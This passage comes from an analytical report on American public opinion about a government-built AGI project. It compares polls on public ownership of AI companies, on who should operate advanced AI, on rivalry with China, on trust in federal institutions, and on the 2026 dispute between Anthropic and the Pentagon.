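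Respondents could also have pictured something much milder than Sanders' bill. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". According to Fortune, companies would donate shares to the fund, which could pay its returns directly to citizens. That would also be "a fund owned by the American public", although the question did specify that companies would have to hand over half their stock.

Critics of the Sanders plan, according to The Next Web, argue that seizing half of a company's equity would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. They also question its premise, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment. Verasight did not mention these objections to its respondents. Its question used the word "require", which is milder than "forced", the word The Next Web suspected had affected the answers. The lack of counterarguments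 is the more serious weakness. The AI Policy Institute's questions on regulation included counterarguments and still produced large majorities, but nobody knows whether support for the stock transfer would hold up as well.

In another survey, conducted in early June, Verasight gave adults a list of policies and asked them to check all the ones they would want state or federal policymakers to adopt. A tax and dividend was the most popular, at 39.9%, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), and 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. That 39.9% is well below the earlier 69%, but people usually endorse fewer items on a checklist than they would one at a time, and a tax and dividend is not the same as a transfer of stock.

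#### Which party favors ownership

A poll from the previous summer found a quite different party pattern. On August 22, 2025, Plymouth Union Public Research asked 600 people online whether the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 62% agreed, including 83% of Republicans. A slim majority of Democrats (51%) opposed the idea, and independents split 52% to 48%.

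| | Government stakes in subsidized security companies, August 2025 | Half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, June 2026 | The same, naming Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 83% | 59% | 48% |
| Democrats | 49% or less | 82% | not given here |

The obvious explanation is party loyalty. In August 2025, Trump had just announced that the government would take 10% of the chipmaker Intel, so government ownership was a Republican president's policy. By June 2026 it was associated with Sanders, and even people who didn't see his name may have recognized the kind of proposal. If so, the answers partly reflect which politicians people support. But the policies also differ in ways that could lead someone to answer differently on principle. A stake in return for a subsidy is a trade, while the Sanders bill takes stock and gives the companies nothing in return.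 The 2025 question was about national security, which tends to appeal to Republicans, and the 2026 question was about sharing wealth, which tends to appeal to Democrats. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had also said that the government did not plan to interfere in the companies whose shares it held.

The 2025 poll was small, and a group of 200 Republicans or Democrats would have a margin of error of at least 7 points. But the swings of 24 points among Republicans and more than 30 among Democrats are too big to be due to chance. Plymouth Union called its results "bipartisan", which better describes the answers to its other question, on retaliating against Chinese rules for foreign companies, than the answers to this one.

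It seems safe to conclude that most Americans don't reject public ownership of companies on principle, even when the question uses the word "government," as the 2025 one did. It also seems safe to conclude that who supports ownership depends on its sponsor and stated purpose, so majority support for one version is weak evidence of support for another. A national project would be ownership for the sake of security, which resembles the version that Republicans liked and Democrats narrowly opposed.

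### Operation

In a RAND survey, Sargent and colleagues asked the most direct question about who should run advanced AI. They asked respondents whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" the increasingly capable AI systems that developers were building. Respondents had to pick one of seven answers, shown in random order: the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

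"None of the above" was the most common choice, followed by the multinational and public-private partnerships, which together received more than half of the choices among the named options. Sargent and colleagues describe support for private firms and the U.S. government as moderate.

That order means at most a quarter of respondents chose "the U.S. Government". At least three other answers were more popular, so if it had received 26%, the four shares would have added up to more than 100%.

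The format of the question makes this result look worse for a national project than it is. People who wanted the government involved could split their votes among three answers, because the government would also be a partner in a public-private partnership and the United States would presumably belong to a multinational one. People who wanted private firms alone had only one answer. The question also recorded only first choices, so it does not show how many people would accept a national project. Someone who would be content with a federal laboratory but slightly preferred a partnership, for example, was not counted as choosing the government.

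The survey is firmer evidence against another idea, that Americans naturally picture their own government when they think about who should control powerful AI. Respondents could have named it, but most chose something else.

#### What "none of the above" means

Sargent and colleagues prefer to read "none of the above" as no opinion, but it could also mean that the respondent trusts none of these institutions. A good case for a government project might win over people who have no opinion, but people who distrust every institution on the list would oppose any operator, and they belong with the people who have not agreed to anyone building such systems.

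A good argument for the researchers' interpretation is that the list had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had no other answer to choose. Other surveys show that many people have no view. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 33% were unsure. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the U.S. government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge the safety of a disputed model, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

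The researchers' statistical model also offers some support. It estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the odds of choosing a given institution instead of "none of the above". Men's odds of choosing a public-private partnership were about 2.6 times women's (a coefficient of 0.942, which converts to e^0.942). The odds for people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were about 2.9 times those for people with incomes under $25,000. So women and people on low incomes were more likely to choose "none of the above" over a partnership. These groups also tend to answer "don't know" more often in political surveys.

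People who thought American leadership in AI was important were less likely to choose "none of the above" over any of the other six answers, including "no oversight necessary". Each extra point on the 10-point importance scale was associated with about 26% higher odds of choosing the U.S. government over "none of the above". This could be because "none of the above" attracts people who don't care much about AI, or because it attracts people who want nobody to build powerful AI, since both groups would give American leadership a low score.

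Respondents who rated monitoring AI as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the U.S. government over "none of the above", but less likely to choose private firms over "none". Each extra point on the importance rating lowered the odds of choosing private firms over "none" by about 9%. Some people who chose "none" therefore seem to have cared about oversight and rejected private firms, rather than simply being indifferent.

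The strongest evidence for distrust comes from a different survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which is the source of the Future of Life Institute's findings. It asked whom people trust for guidance on AI safety, and one in five trusted nobody on its list. Among the quarter of respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 26% trusted nobody. Ignorance can't explain this distrust, since the best-informed people were, if anything, more likely to express it.

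The researchers are probably right about many of the people who chose "none of the above" and wrong about a sizable minority. The RAND data can't show how many fall into each group, but a separate "don't know" option would have.

#### Who should decide, and who should build

In a survey conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025, Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". It asked about expert-level AI and superhuman AI separately. For both, the three most popular answers were international scientific organizations, national government regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. The technology companies developing the systems came fourth.

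This question is about who decides, and a regulator can decide without building anything. It still adds to the RAND result, because two pollsters using different lists found that international bodies did at least as well as the national government. That is evidence against the view that the public wants a purely American project, though an international scientific organization may appeal to people mostly because nobody has a grievance against it.

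The order varied with how much people knew about current AI. Those who knew most put international scientific organizations first and independent scientific organizations second for both kinds of system. The middle group put national regulators first for superhuman AI. The 15% who knew least put the technology companies first. Because the best-informed group ranked both kinds of scientific organization above the government, better public understanding of AI might not increase support for the government.

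The published margin of error, 2.2 points, is what a simple random sample of 2,000 would have. With a design effect like Annenberg's, it would be about 2.8 points. The difference doesn't affect the broad order of the list, but it could matter for the gaps between neighboring items.

A year later the same firm asked a simpler question in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The survey's definition covered AI that outperforms people at almost any task, including science, strategy and persuasion. About 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

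The question was about companies building superintelligence. Voters could oppose this because they think superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, or because they think companies shouldn't be the ones to build it. Those with the second reason might support a government project. The finding on control suggests that the first reason is common, since if people can't control superintelligence, government officials presumably can't either. The AI Policy Institute's June survey has the same ambiguity. In it, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, but the pollsters did not ask whether a government laboratory should meet the same condition.

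The one recent poll that mentions the public operating AI covered only Democratic voters. In September 2026 the Center for Strategic Politics, polling for Phillips, asked them about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. Phillips wrote in Jacobin that supermajorities supported it for health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority did for railroads. For AI he reported only that far more voters supported it than opposed it, which suggests that support fell short of half. Groceries were among the industries with the least support.

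The conditions of this poll favored the idea. Phillips supports nationalization, commissioned the poll and wrote it up, and three months earlier Democrats had been the party most open to the stock transfer. The question also combines ownership and operation, so someone who wants the public to own AI but not operate it had no answer that fit exactly. "Public" is also vague, as it is in "owned by the American public", and may suggest a utility with an elected board more readily than a secured federal laboratory.

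### Whether support falls from one level to the next

The results below are the most comparable ones available, although the questions differ a good deal.

| Level | What respondents judged | Source | In favor | Could respondents stay neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | A federal power to block risky AI systems | Verasight, June 2026 | 81% | No |
| Regulate | Standards led by the government, not companies | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 62% | Yes, 14% unsure |
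| Own | Half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | Verasight, June 2026 | 69% | No |
| Run | The U.S. government as the most trusted operator | Sargent and colleagues, spring 2025 | 25% at most | Only through "none of the above" |

The Verasight survey is the best source for comparing support for regulation with support for ownership, because the same people answered both questions on the same days and in the same format. Support was 81% for regulation and 69% for ownership, a difference well outside the margin of error.

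Nearly all of the fall in support came from Republicans and older people. Republican support dropped from 80% for the power to block a system to 59% for the stock transfer, while Democratic support barely changed, at 83% and 82%. Among adults 65 and older, support fell from 84% to 62%, while among those under 30 it stayed about the same, at 80% and 81%. The age groups in half of the sample are small, with margins of error of about 9 points, but the 22-point drop among older people is more than twice that. Older people and Republicans were less willing to accept government ownership of the companies than regulation, at least when the purpose was to spread wealth.

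The poll results on ownership and operation can't be fairly compared. Verasight's 69% is the share who said yes to a single proposal, a public fund, while RAND's "25% at most" is the share who picked the U.S. government as operator from seven options. The public fund would surely have scored below 69% as one of seven kinds of owner, and the government would surely have scored above a quarter if RAND had asked only whether people would accept it as an operator. Support for the government running AI is probably lower than support for it regulating or owning AI, because people prefer shared arrangements when they can choose them and because CBS News found that they want the companies to keep part of the responsibility, but the size of the difference is unknown.

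Pollsters could measure this with one question in which a single phrase varied at random. The question would ask whether people support or oppose a law under which the federal government would do one of three things: set safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, own half of those companies, or build and operate the systems itself in place of the companies. Each respondent would see only one version, and every version would offer "not sure" and "no opinion" separately from "oppose". With a design effect like Annenberg's, estimating the differences between versions to within 5 percentage points would take about 1,300 people per version. The total of 3,900 is about three times the size of a typical national poll.

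If support for the third version were within a few points of support for the first, advocates of a national project would have the evidence of public backing that they now lack. If the third version drew much more opposition, there would be a solid case that the public wants oversight but not government operation. If only the third version drew a large "not sure" share, that would mean Americans have not formed a view on the question that a classified project would decide for them.

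## Whether rivalry with China makes a government project more acceptable

The main argument for a secret national project is that China would otherwise build AGI first. If Americans find this persuasive, polls that don't mention China could understate the support a project would have once its advocates made their case. In several polls about competition with China, large majorities want the United States to lead, but large majorities also prefer caution to a race. Most of the apparent conflict between these results disappears when the questions are compared closely. It is still unknown whether rivalry makes people want the government, and not just the country, to build AI. The only evidence comes from a statistical model by Sargent and colleagues.

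### How much Americans want the country to lead

RAND's 72%, from spring 2025, is the share of respondents who rated American leadership 6 or higher on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). In RAND's full published distribution, 56% answered 8 or higher and 44% answered 9 or 10.

More than a year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported a much lower figure for almost the same question, but the two surveys agree fairly well. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults from a probability panel, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it "somewhat important", for a total of 77% (Pew Research Center, 2026, questionnaire results). Taken together, the surveys suggest that about three-quarters of Americans think leadership matters at least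 somewhat, and a little under half think it matters a great deal. The headline figures differ because RAND's includes everyone in the first group, while Pew's includes only those in the second.

The Associated Press and NORC poll, published in October 2026, fits the same pattern. Between September 24 and 28, interviewers asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Slightly under half called competition with countries like China extremely or very important, close to Pew's 43%. The list also included keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, which was about as popular. Respondents could rate every goal extremely important, but seeing competition beside jobs and safety may have made it look less urgent than it does in a question of its own.

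CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, although they also want development to slow down. These views are compatible if someone wants both countries to slow down and the United States to stay ahead. A person could also want two things that conflict without having considered which matters more.

The importance Americans place on leading in AI varies by party and age. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people 65 and older saying so and 26% of those under 30. People will also react differently to the claim that China might win, because they disagree about which country is ahead now. Only 12% told Pew that the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% said China was, 18% called the two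 about equal and 33% were not sure.

### What people would give up to stay ahead

Since 2023, the AI Policy Institute has asked what people would sacrifice for American leadership in AI, usually by making them choose. Questions about whether leadership is important don't measure this. In the institute's September 2023 poll, reported by Vox, 67% of voters wanted limits on how powerful AI models could become even if American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. The poll presented five versions of the argument that it is better for America to have the technology than China, and a majority rejected each one.

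The institute's June 2024 poll found the same preference, but the wording encouraged it. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters who feared China had a reason to choose it. In another question, 50% wanted the country to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build as fast as possible to outpace China. That question assumed the United States had an advantage, which few respondents in Pew's 2026 survey believed.

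The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, but a sponsor with the opposite leaning got a similar result. America's New Majority Project (2024), working with former House speaker Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich360, surveyed 2,000 registered voters in May 2024. It asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited its development, and 66% chose limits. Among voters the project counts as part of its "New Majority", it reported a 15% increase in support for rapid development in response to the threat of China becoming the world leader, but it still described rapid development as a minority position.

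The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has more recent results from the June survey of likely voters. Two of the survey's questions appear below with the earlier ones.

| Poll | Option that gave priority to speed or company freedom | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | No limits on how powerful models become: 14% | Limits, even if American companies fall behind: 67% |
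| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Build as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% | Use the American lead to enforce restrictions: 50% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Help American companies develop AI quickly: 19% | Review advanced models for serious risks: 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Give developers the freedom to innovate: 17% | Keep AI from enemies and keep the strategic advantage: 71% |

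The last row seems to show support for rivalry and the other rows opposition to it, although the same people answered both 2026 questions. The losing options would all give AI companies more freedom. Respondents preferred a strategic advantage to freedom for developers, but rejected a race when winning it meant leaving the companies alone. Even the 2023 question described the cost of limits as American companies falling behind, rather than the country.

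This matters for a national project because the government could race China without giving the companies free rein. People who rejected the race in these polls may have been rejecting a race led by Silicon Valley, or they may equally have thought that racing was dangerous whoever did it. The poll questions don't distinguish between these reasons.

When pollsters ask about specific ways to compete, clear majorities of Americans support keeping American technology away from China. In the June 2026 survey, 64% backed export controls on AI software and hardware and 16% opposed them. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports 66% and 63% support for two bills to tighten controls on chip exports. Export controls also offer a way to reconcile the CBS findings, since they could keep the United States ahead without speeding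 up its AI development.

One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a government project is that private laboratories cannot keep Chinese spies out. But the public already favors a milder remedy. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 70% supported requiring companies to protect powerful models against foreign governments, and 14% opposed it. Advocates of a national project would have to persuade people that this requirement wouldn't work, which is a technical question.

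Most respondents also supported international cooperation despite the rivalry. The institute told them that international safety standards could slow American progress while China continued without restrictions. Even so, 55% supported shared standards and 26% opposed them. Republicans supported them by a narrower margin, 49% to 33%.

### Whom people who fear China would trust

Sargent and colleagues can test whether fear of China is correlated with trust in the government, because they asked the same people about both. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they would be if China were the world leader in AI, and 38% answered 10. They also chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced systems.

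The researchers' model is a multinomial logit, which compares each answer with "none of the above". For the U.S. government, the equation is

ln( P(government) / P(none) ) = −4.316 + 0.135 × concern + 0.231 × leadership + 0.111 × monitoring + terms for age, income and sex

The fraction in brackets is the odds, or how likely the person is to name the government relative to "none of the above". "Concern" is the rating for Chinese leadership, "leadership" is the importance of American leadership, and "monitoring" is the importance of overseeing AI. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each extra point of concern multiplies the odds by e^0.135, or about 1.14. Ten extra points multiply them by e^1.35, or about 3.9.

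| Answer compared with "none of the above" | Coefficient for concern about China | Odds multiplied by, per point | Odds multiplied by, over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. government | 0.135 (significant at 1%) | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| Private firms | 0.108 (significant at 5%) | 1.11 | 2.9 |
| Foreign government | 0.113 (not significant) | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Public-private partnership | 0.044 (not significant) | 1.04 | 1.6 |
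| No oversight necessary | 0.000 (not significant) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Multinational partnership | −0.046 (not significant) | 0.96 | 0.6 |

The figure of 3.9 is the multiple by which the odds of choosing the government over one other answer increase, not the multiple by which the government's share increases. As an invented example, suppose that among people with no concern about China, 10% chose the government, 10% private firms, 18% a public-private partnership, 25% a multinational partnership and 35% "none of the above", with 1% for each remaining answer. The coefficients then imply that among otherwise similar people with the highest concern, 26% would choose the government, 20% private firms, 10% a multinational partnership and 23% "none of the above". The government's share would be about 2.6 times as large, although the odds would be 3.9 times as large.

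The ten-point comparison is also extreme, since 72% of respondents rated their concern at 6 or higher. A more typical comparison is between someone at 6 and someone at 10, whose odds of naming the government differ by a factor of about 1.7.

Concern about China is associated with trust in private firms almost as strongly as with trust in the government. The two coefficients differ by only 0.027, less than the likely standard error of either one, so the survey is not good evidence that worried people prefer the government to companies. They do seem to prefer American operators to multinational ones. This is weak support for a national project, because a person who fears China could be just as content for OpenAI or Google to stay in charge.

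The results for the importance of American leadership support the project's advocates even less. The coefficient for leadership is 0.231 for the U.S. government and 0.250 for a public-private partnership, so people who cared more about leadership were no more drawn to the government than to a partnership. The coefficient for multinational partnerships was also positive, at 0.162. RAND's 72% therefore does not measure support for a government project.

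### Why the regression doesn't show that fear of China causes trust

Sargent and colleagues write that concern about China "increased support" for American operators, but their data show only that the two attitudes occur together, which could have several other explanations.

A third attitude could produce both worry about China and trust in the government with powerful technology. The model controls for age, income, sex and the two other ratings, but not for party, patriotism or general trust in government. Someone who admires the armed forces might hold both views, and changing that person's mind about China might not change their trust in the government. Trust in the government could also increase worry about China, if people who trust it are more inclined to believe its warnings.

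How people use rating scales could also explain some of it, if engaged respondents give higher ratings and are more willing to name an institution. But this explanation fits the results on China less well than those on American leadership, because concern did not raise the odds of naming a multinational partnership.

In RAND's other analysis, people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were not noticeably more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this to mean that the worry reflects views of China in general rather than of AI in particular. If so, news about Taiwan or trade might affect people's views of who should run AI as much as news about AI does.

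The question order also complicates the results, because respondents rated American and Chinese leadership before choosing an operator and so were already thinking about the rivalry. This may have made American operators look better to all of them, and the survey has no comparison group that chose an operator without rating leadership first. Even so, partnerships were more popular than the U.S. government. This is probably the survey's most discouraging result for the national project, since thinking about the rivalry should have increased support for it.

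### What rivalry adds, and how to test it

On this evidence, rivalry with China probably increases support for government control, but not by much. It gives people a reason to want the United States, rather than China, to have powerful AI, which could help to justify regulation, export controls or security rules. It gives them little reason to prefer a government laboratory to a company. Advocates of a national project would also need to argue that the government must build the AI for America to win, and the polls don't show whether the public would accept that argument.

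An experiment could directly measure how talk of rivalry with China affects support for a government project. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a January 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, tested a similar question by giving random groups of respondents different messages about an arms race between the two countries. Most of the messages changed opinions very little, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The experiment took place years before ChatGPT and concerned military spending, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that talk of a race may not make people want to join it.

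A better test for a government project would randomly divide respondents into four groups. Two groups would say whether they support or oppose the federal government building AGI, and the other two whether they support or oppose American companies building it. In each pair, one group would first read that China is trying to build AGI and might succeed before the United States. If reading this raised support for the government by 10 points and support for companies by 9, it would have made people more eager for American AGI without making them prefer a government project. A 10-point rise for the government with no change for companies would support the advocates' claim that rivalry with China makes a government project more acceptable.

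Two groups of about 1,300 people would again be enough to measure the sentence's effect on support for the government to within 5 points. Comparing that effect with the effect on support for companies would take about 10,300 people in all for the same precision, because the comparison includes the sampling error of all four groups.

A single sentence might also have no effect because respondents have heard the argument so often that it already shapes their answers. The researchers could avoid this problem by showing one group a real expert's judgment that China leads and another group a real expert's judgment that the United States does. A third of Americans told Pew Research Center that they didn't know which country was more advanced, so this information would be new to many respondents.

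## Trust in the military, the intelligence agencies and the White House

When a poll asks about "the government", respondents have to imagine which part of it would be in charge. A classified AGI project might be run by the Pentagon, an intelligence agency, the Department of Energy or the White House. Americans trust some of these institutions much more than others, and their trust depends heavily on their party and on who is president.

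### Who Americans trusted to build AI in 2018

The most direct evidence, which is also the oldest, comes from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. YouGov asked 2,000 adults, on behalf of Zhang and Dafoe, how much confidence they had in various organizations to develop AI. Each respondent rated five organizations, drawn at random from a list of 15. University researchers came first, with 50% expressing "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence, and the U.S. military had 49%. Technology companies, nonprofits and American intelligence organizations came slightly lower. About 670 people rated each organization, so the margin of error was at least 4 points, and the universities and the military were effectively tied.

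On a second question, about managing the development and use of AI in the public's interest, 41% had confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. Almost twice as many people had confidence in the military to build AI as in the federal government to manage it, although the military is part of the federal government.

The difference between the two tasks may explain some of this. Zhang and Dafoe think the answers reflect people's general feelings about institutions. They cite a 2016 Pew survey in which a large majority had confidence in the military and in scientists, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. If they are right, "the military" makes people think of soldiers and "the federal government" makes them think of politicians. Opinion of a national project would then vary with whether a pollster said the military or the federal government would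 run it.

The result is weak evidence of public opinion on AGI, because respondents had read a short explanation of AI earlier in the survey, with examples such as translation and disease diagnosis. A respondent could trust the Army to build translation software without endorsing an Army AGI project.

No later poll appears to have repeated the question. Sargent and colleagues came closest in 2025, but they listed "the U.S. Government" as a possible operator and did not list the military or any agency separately. The best substitutes are general ratings of each institution, which probably overstate trust on AI. In the same month as Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Gallup found that 74% of Americans had high confidence in the military, while 49% trusted it to develop AI.

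### How the institutions rate now

Two surveys cover most of the likely government operators of frontier AI. For *June Wave 1* (2026), Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone and asked whether they had a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each institution. For *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), YouGov asked 1,063 adult citizens from an opt-in panel in February to rate agencies on a five-point scale from "very trustworthy" to "very untrustworthy". The table combines the percentages who gave the two most positive answers in each survey.

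| Institution | Poll | Everyone | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military | Gallup | 61% | 88% | 61% | 42% |
| The presidency | Gallup | 27% | 74% | 20% | 4% |
| Large technology companies | Gallup | 20% | 29% | 19% | 13% |
| Department of Defense | YouGov | 35% | 62% | 27% | 16% |
| FBI | YouGov | 33% | 52% | 24% | 23% |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | YouGov | 29% | 51% | 19% | 20% |
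| CIA | YouGov | 26% | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| NASA | YouGov | 52% | 53% | 48% | 57% |

The military is far ahead of every other candidate at 61%, but the Department of Defense is at only 35%. Some of this gap comes from the question format, since YouGov let people answer "neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy" and 23% did. But Gallup's own surveys show a similar gap. In June 2025, 62% had high confidence in the military, and that September 48% thought the Department of Defense was doing an excellent or good job, according to Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025). Officials and contractors would run an AGI project, so the department's rating is probably the better guide to public trust in one.

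Views of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, are evenly divided. In YouGov's survey, 29% called it trustworthy, 29% untrustworthy and 29% neither, and 13% didn't know. The CIA did worse, with 37% calling it untrustworthy. Its job rating in Gallup's surveys also fell 10 points, from 40% in September 2024 (Gallup, 2024) to 30% in September 2025. About 700 people rated the agency in 2024, so a fall of that size is probably real.

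Ratings of the FBI depend heavily on the question asked. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults from September 28 to October 4, 48% had a favorable view of the FBI and 36% an unfavorable one. In YouGov's survey, slightly more people had called it untrustworthy than trustworthy. Results differed even more for the State and Justice departments that autumn. Pew found that 42% viewed the State Department favorably and 40% the Justice Department, while Gallup put both at 27%, according to *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup asks whether a department's work is excellent, good, only fair or poor. A person who thinks a department is passable will probably say "only fair", which counts as a negative answer, but might tell Pew that their view is favorable.

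Headlines about the same institutions can conflict. *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported in October that Gallup's ratings of the Defense, State and Justice Departments had reached new lows. A month later, *Fewer Americans think ICE or the CDC is doing a good job* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that most of the agencies in the Pew and Gallup surveys had received generally positive ratings.

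The Department of Energy is missing from both YouGov's list of 25 agencies and Pew's list of 12. It is an obvious candidate to run a national project because it oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and leads the Genesis Mission. People may know too little about the department to rate it, which could help a project because they hold no grudge against the department, or hurt it because they have no goodwill toward the department either.

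### The president, the parties and the companies

Of the three institutions, the White House has the weakest public support. In Gallup's June survey, 55% of adults had very little confidence in the presidency or none at all. An earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, found that only 11% of voters thought the president should regulate AI, about the same as the share who wanted no regulation. These results matter for the Super Intelligence Force because it answers to the president.

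In October's Associated Press and NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but their disapproval may not be only about him. Few Americans in the poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Voters in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March also did not trust either party to handle AI adequately, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

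Advocates of a national project could answer that people trust the companies even less. Their best evidence is the June 2026 Fox News poll in which Big Tech overtook big government as the greater threat, 52% to 47%. That 5-point lead is within the margin of error, which is about 6 points for the difference between two answers in a sample of about 1,000. But big government led by 23 points in 2019, and the change since then is much too large to be chance. A change of president can't explain it, because Trump was in office both times. Republicans and independents were split in 2026, so Big Tech's lead came mostly from Democrats.

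Fear of the companies hasn't made people more confident in the government. Between 2020 and 2026, Gallup's confidence figure fell by 12 points for both large technology companies and the presidency, and by 11 for the military. In the past year, the share with little or no confidence in technology companies rose from 32% to 41%, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. The military's figure hardly moved over the same year, and the presidency's fell by 3 points.

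Pew's polling on AI specifically found the opposite pattern to Fox's. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The table shows the share of respondents who had not too much or no confidence.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively** | | |
| Everyone | 62% | 67% |
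| Republicans and leaners | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and leaners | 54% | 74% |
| **U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | |
| Everyone | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans and leaners | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats and leaners | 59% | 65% |

In Pew's 2026 survey, more people in both parties doubted the government than doubted the companies. This can be consistent with the Fox result, because Fox asked which institution was more dangerous and Pew asked how well each would do a job. Someone may think the government is both less dangerous and less competent than the companies. A national project would need people to trust that it is both safe and competent.

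Someone who thinks Congress is too slow to write good rules could still trust a government laboratory to do good engineering. The polls on regulation can't rule this out, but the 67% figure is discouraging.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the public could react to a real conflict over the military's use of frontier AI. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in late February to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the administration labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Until shortly before then, Anthropic had been the only one of its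 peers approved for use in classified military systems, according to Military Times' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026).

Several organizations ran polls on the dispute within about two weeks:

- The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) found on February 25, two days before Trump's order, that 53% would let companies restrict how their AI is used, including bans on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only 29% would require companies to give the military full access.
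- Demand Progress (2026), a progressive advocacy group, surveyed 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8. It found that 53% thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% said the same about analyzing Americans' personal data.
- Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, and nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.
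- A Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults for ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, found that about three-quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Two of these sponsors campaign for limits, but ITIF, which generally favors lighter regulation of technology, also found that 53% supported letting companies restrict the use of their AI. None of the results shows that people trust Anthropic more than the military in general. Support was highest in the ARI survey, which asked about the limits themselves, and lower in the polls that asked whether a company could impose them or which side respondents took. Many people seem to have cared more about what the military would do with the AI than about who set the rules.

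The dispute is relevant to a national project because Anthropic could refuse. If the government built and operated the AI itself, there would be no outside supplier to object. The polls suggest that about half the public wants someone to be able to refuse, but none included a question on whether a court, Congress or an inspector general would do as well as a company.

Confidence in the military doesn't automatically extend to its use of AI. In June, 88% of Republicans had high confidence in the military. But among Republicans who knew about the dispute in February, only 44% told ITIF that penalizing Anthropic was necessary for national security, while 39% called it government overreach and 16% were unsure. ITIF also found that 65% of Republicans backed limits on how AI can be used even if the government wants to use it differently, but only 43% did when the question stated the trade-off with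 military access.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, raised a concern that the pollsters had not asked about. She told the Associated Press that chatbots make too many mistakes for use in weapons, and blamed both Anthropic's marketing and the Pentagon. In *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, described a "fraying social contract" among the companies, the government and the public.

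Most Americans had probably not followed military AI closely. In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). Trust in the military could rise or fall as more people learn how it uses AI.

### Trust that follows the president

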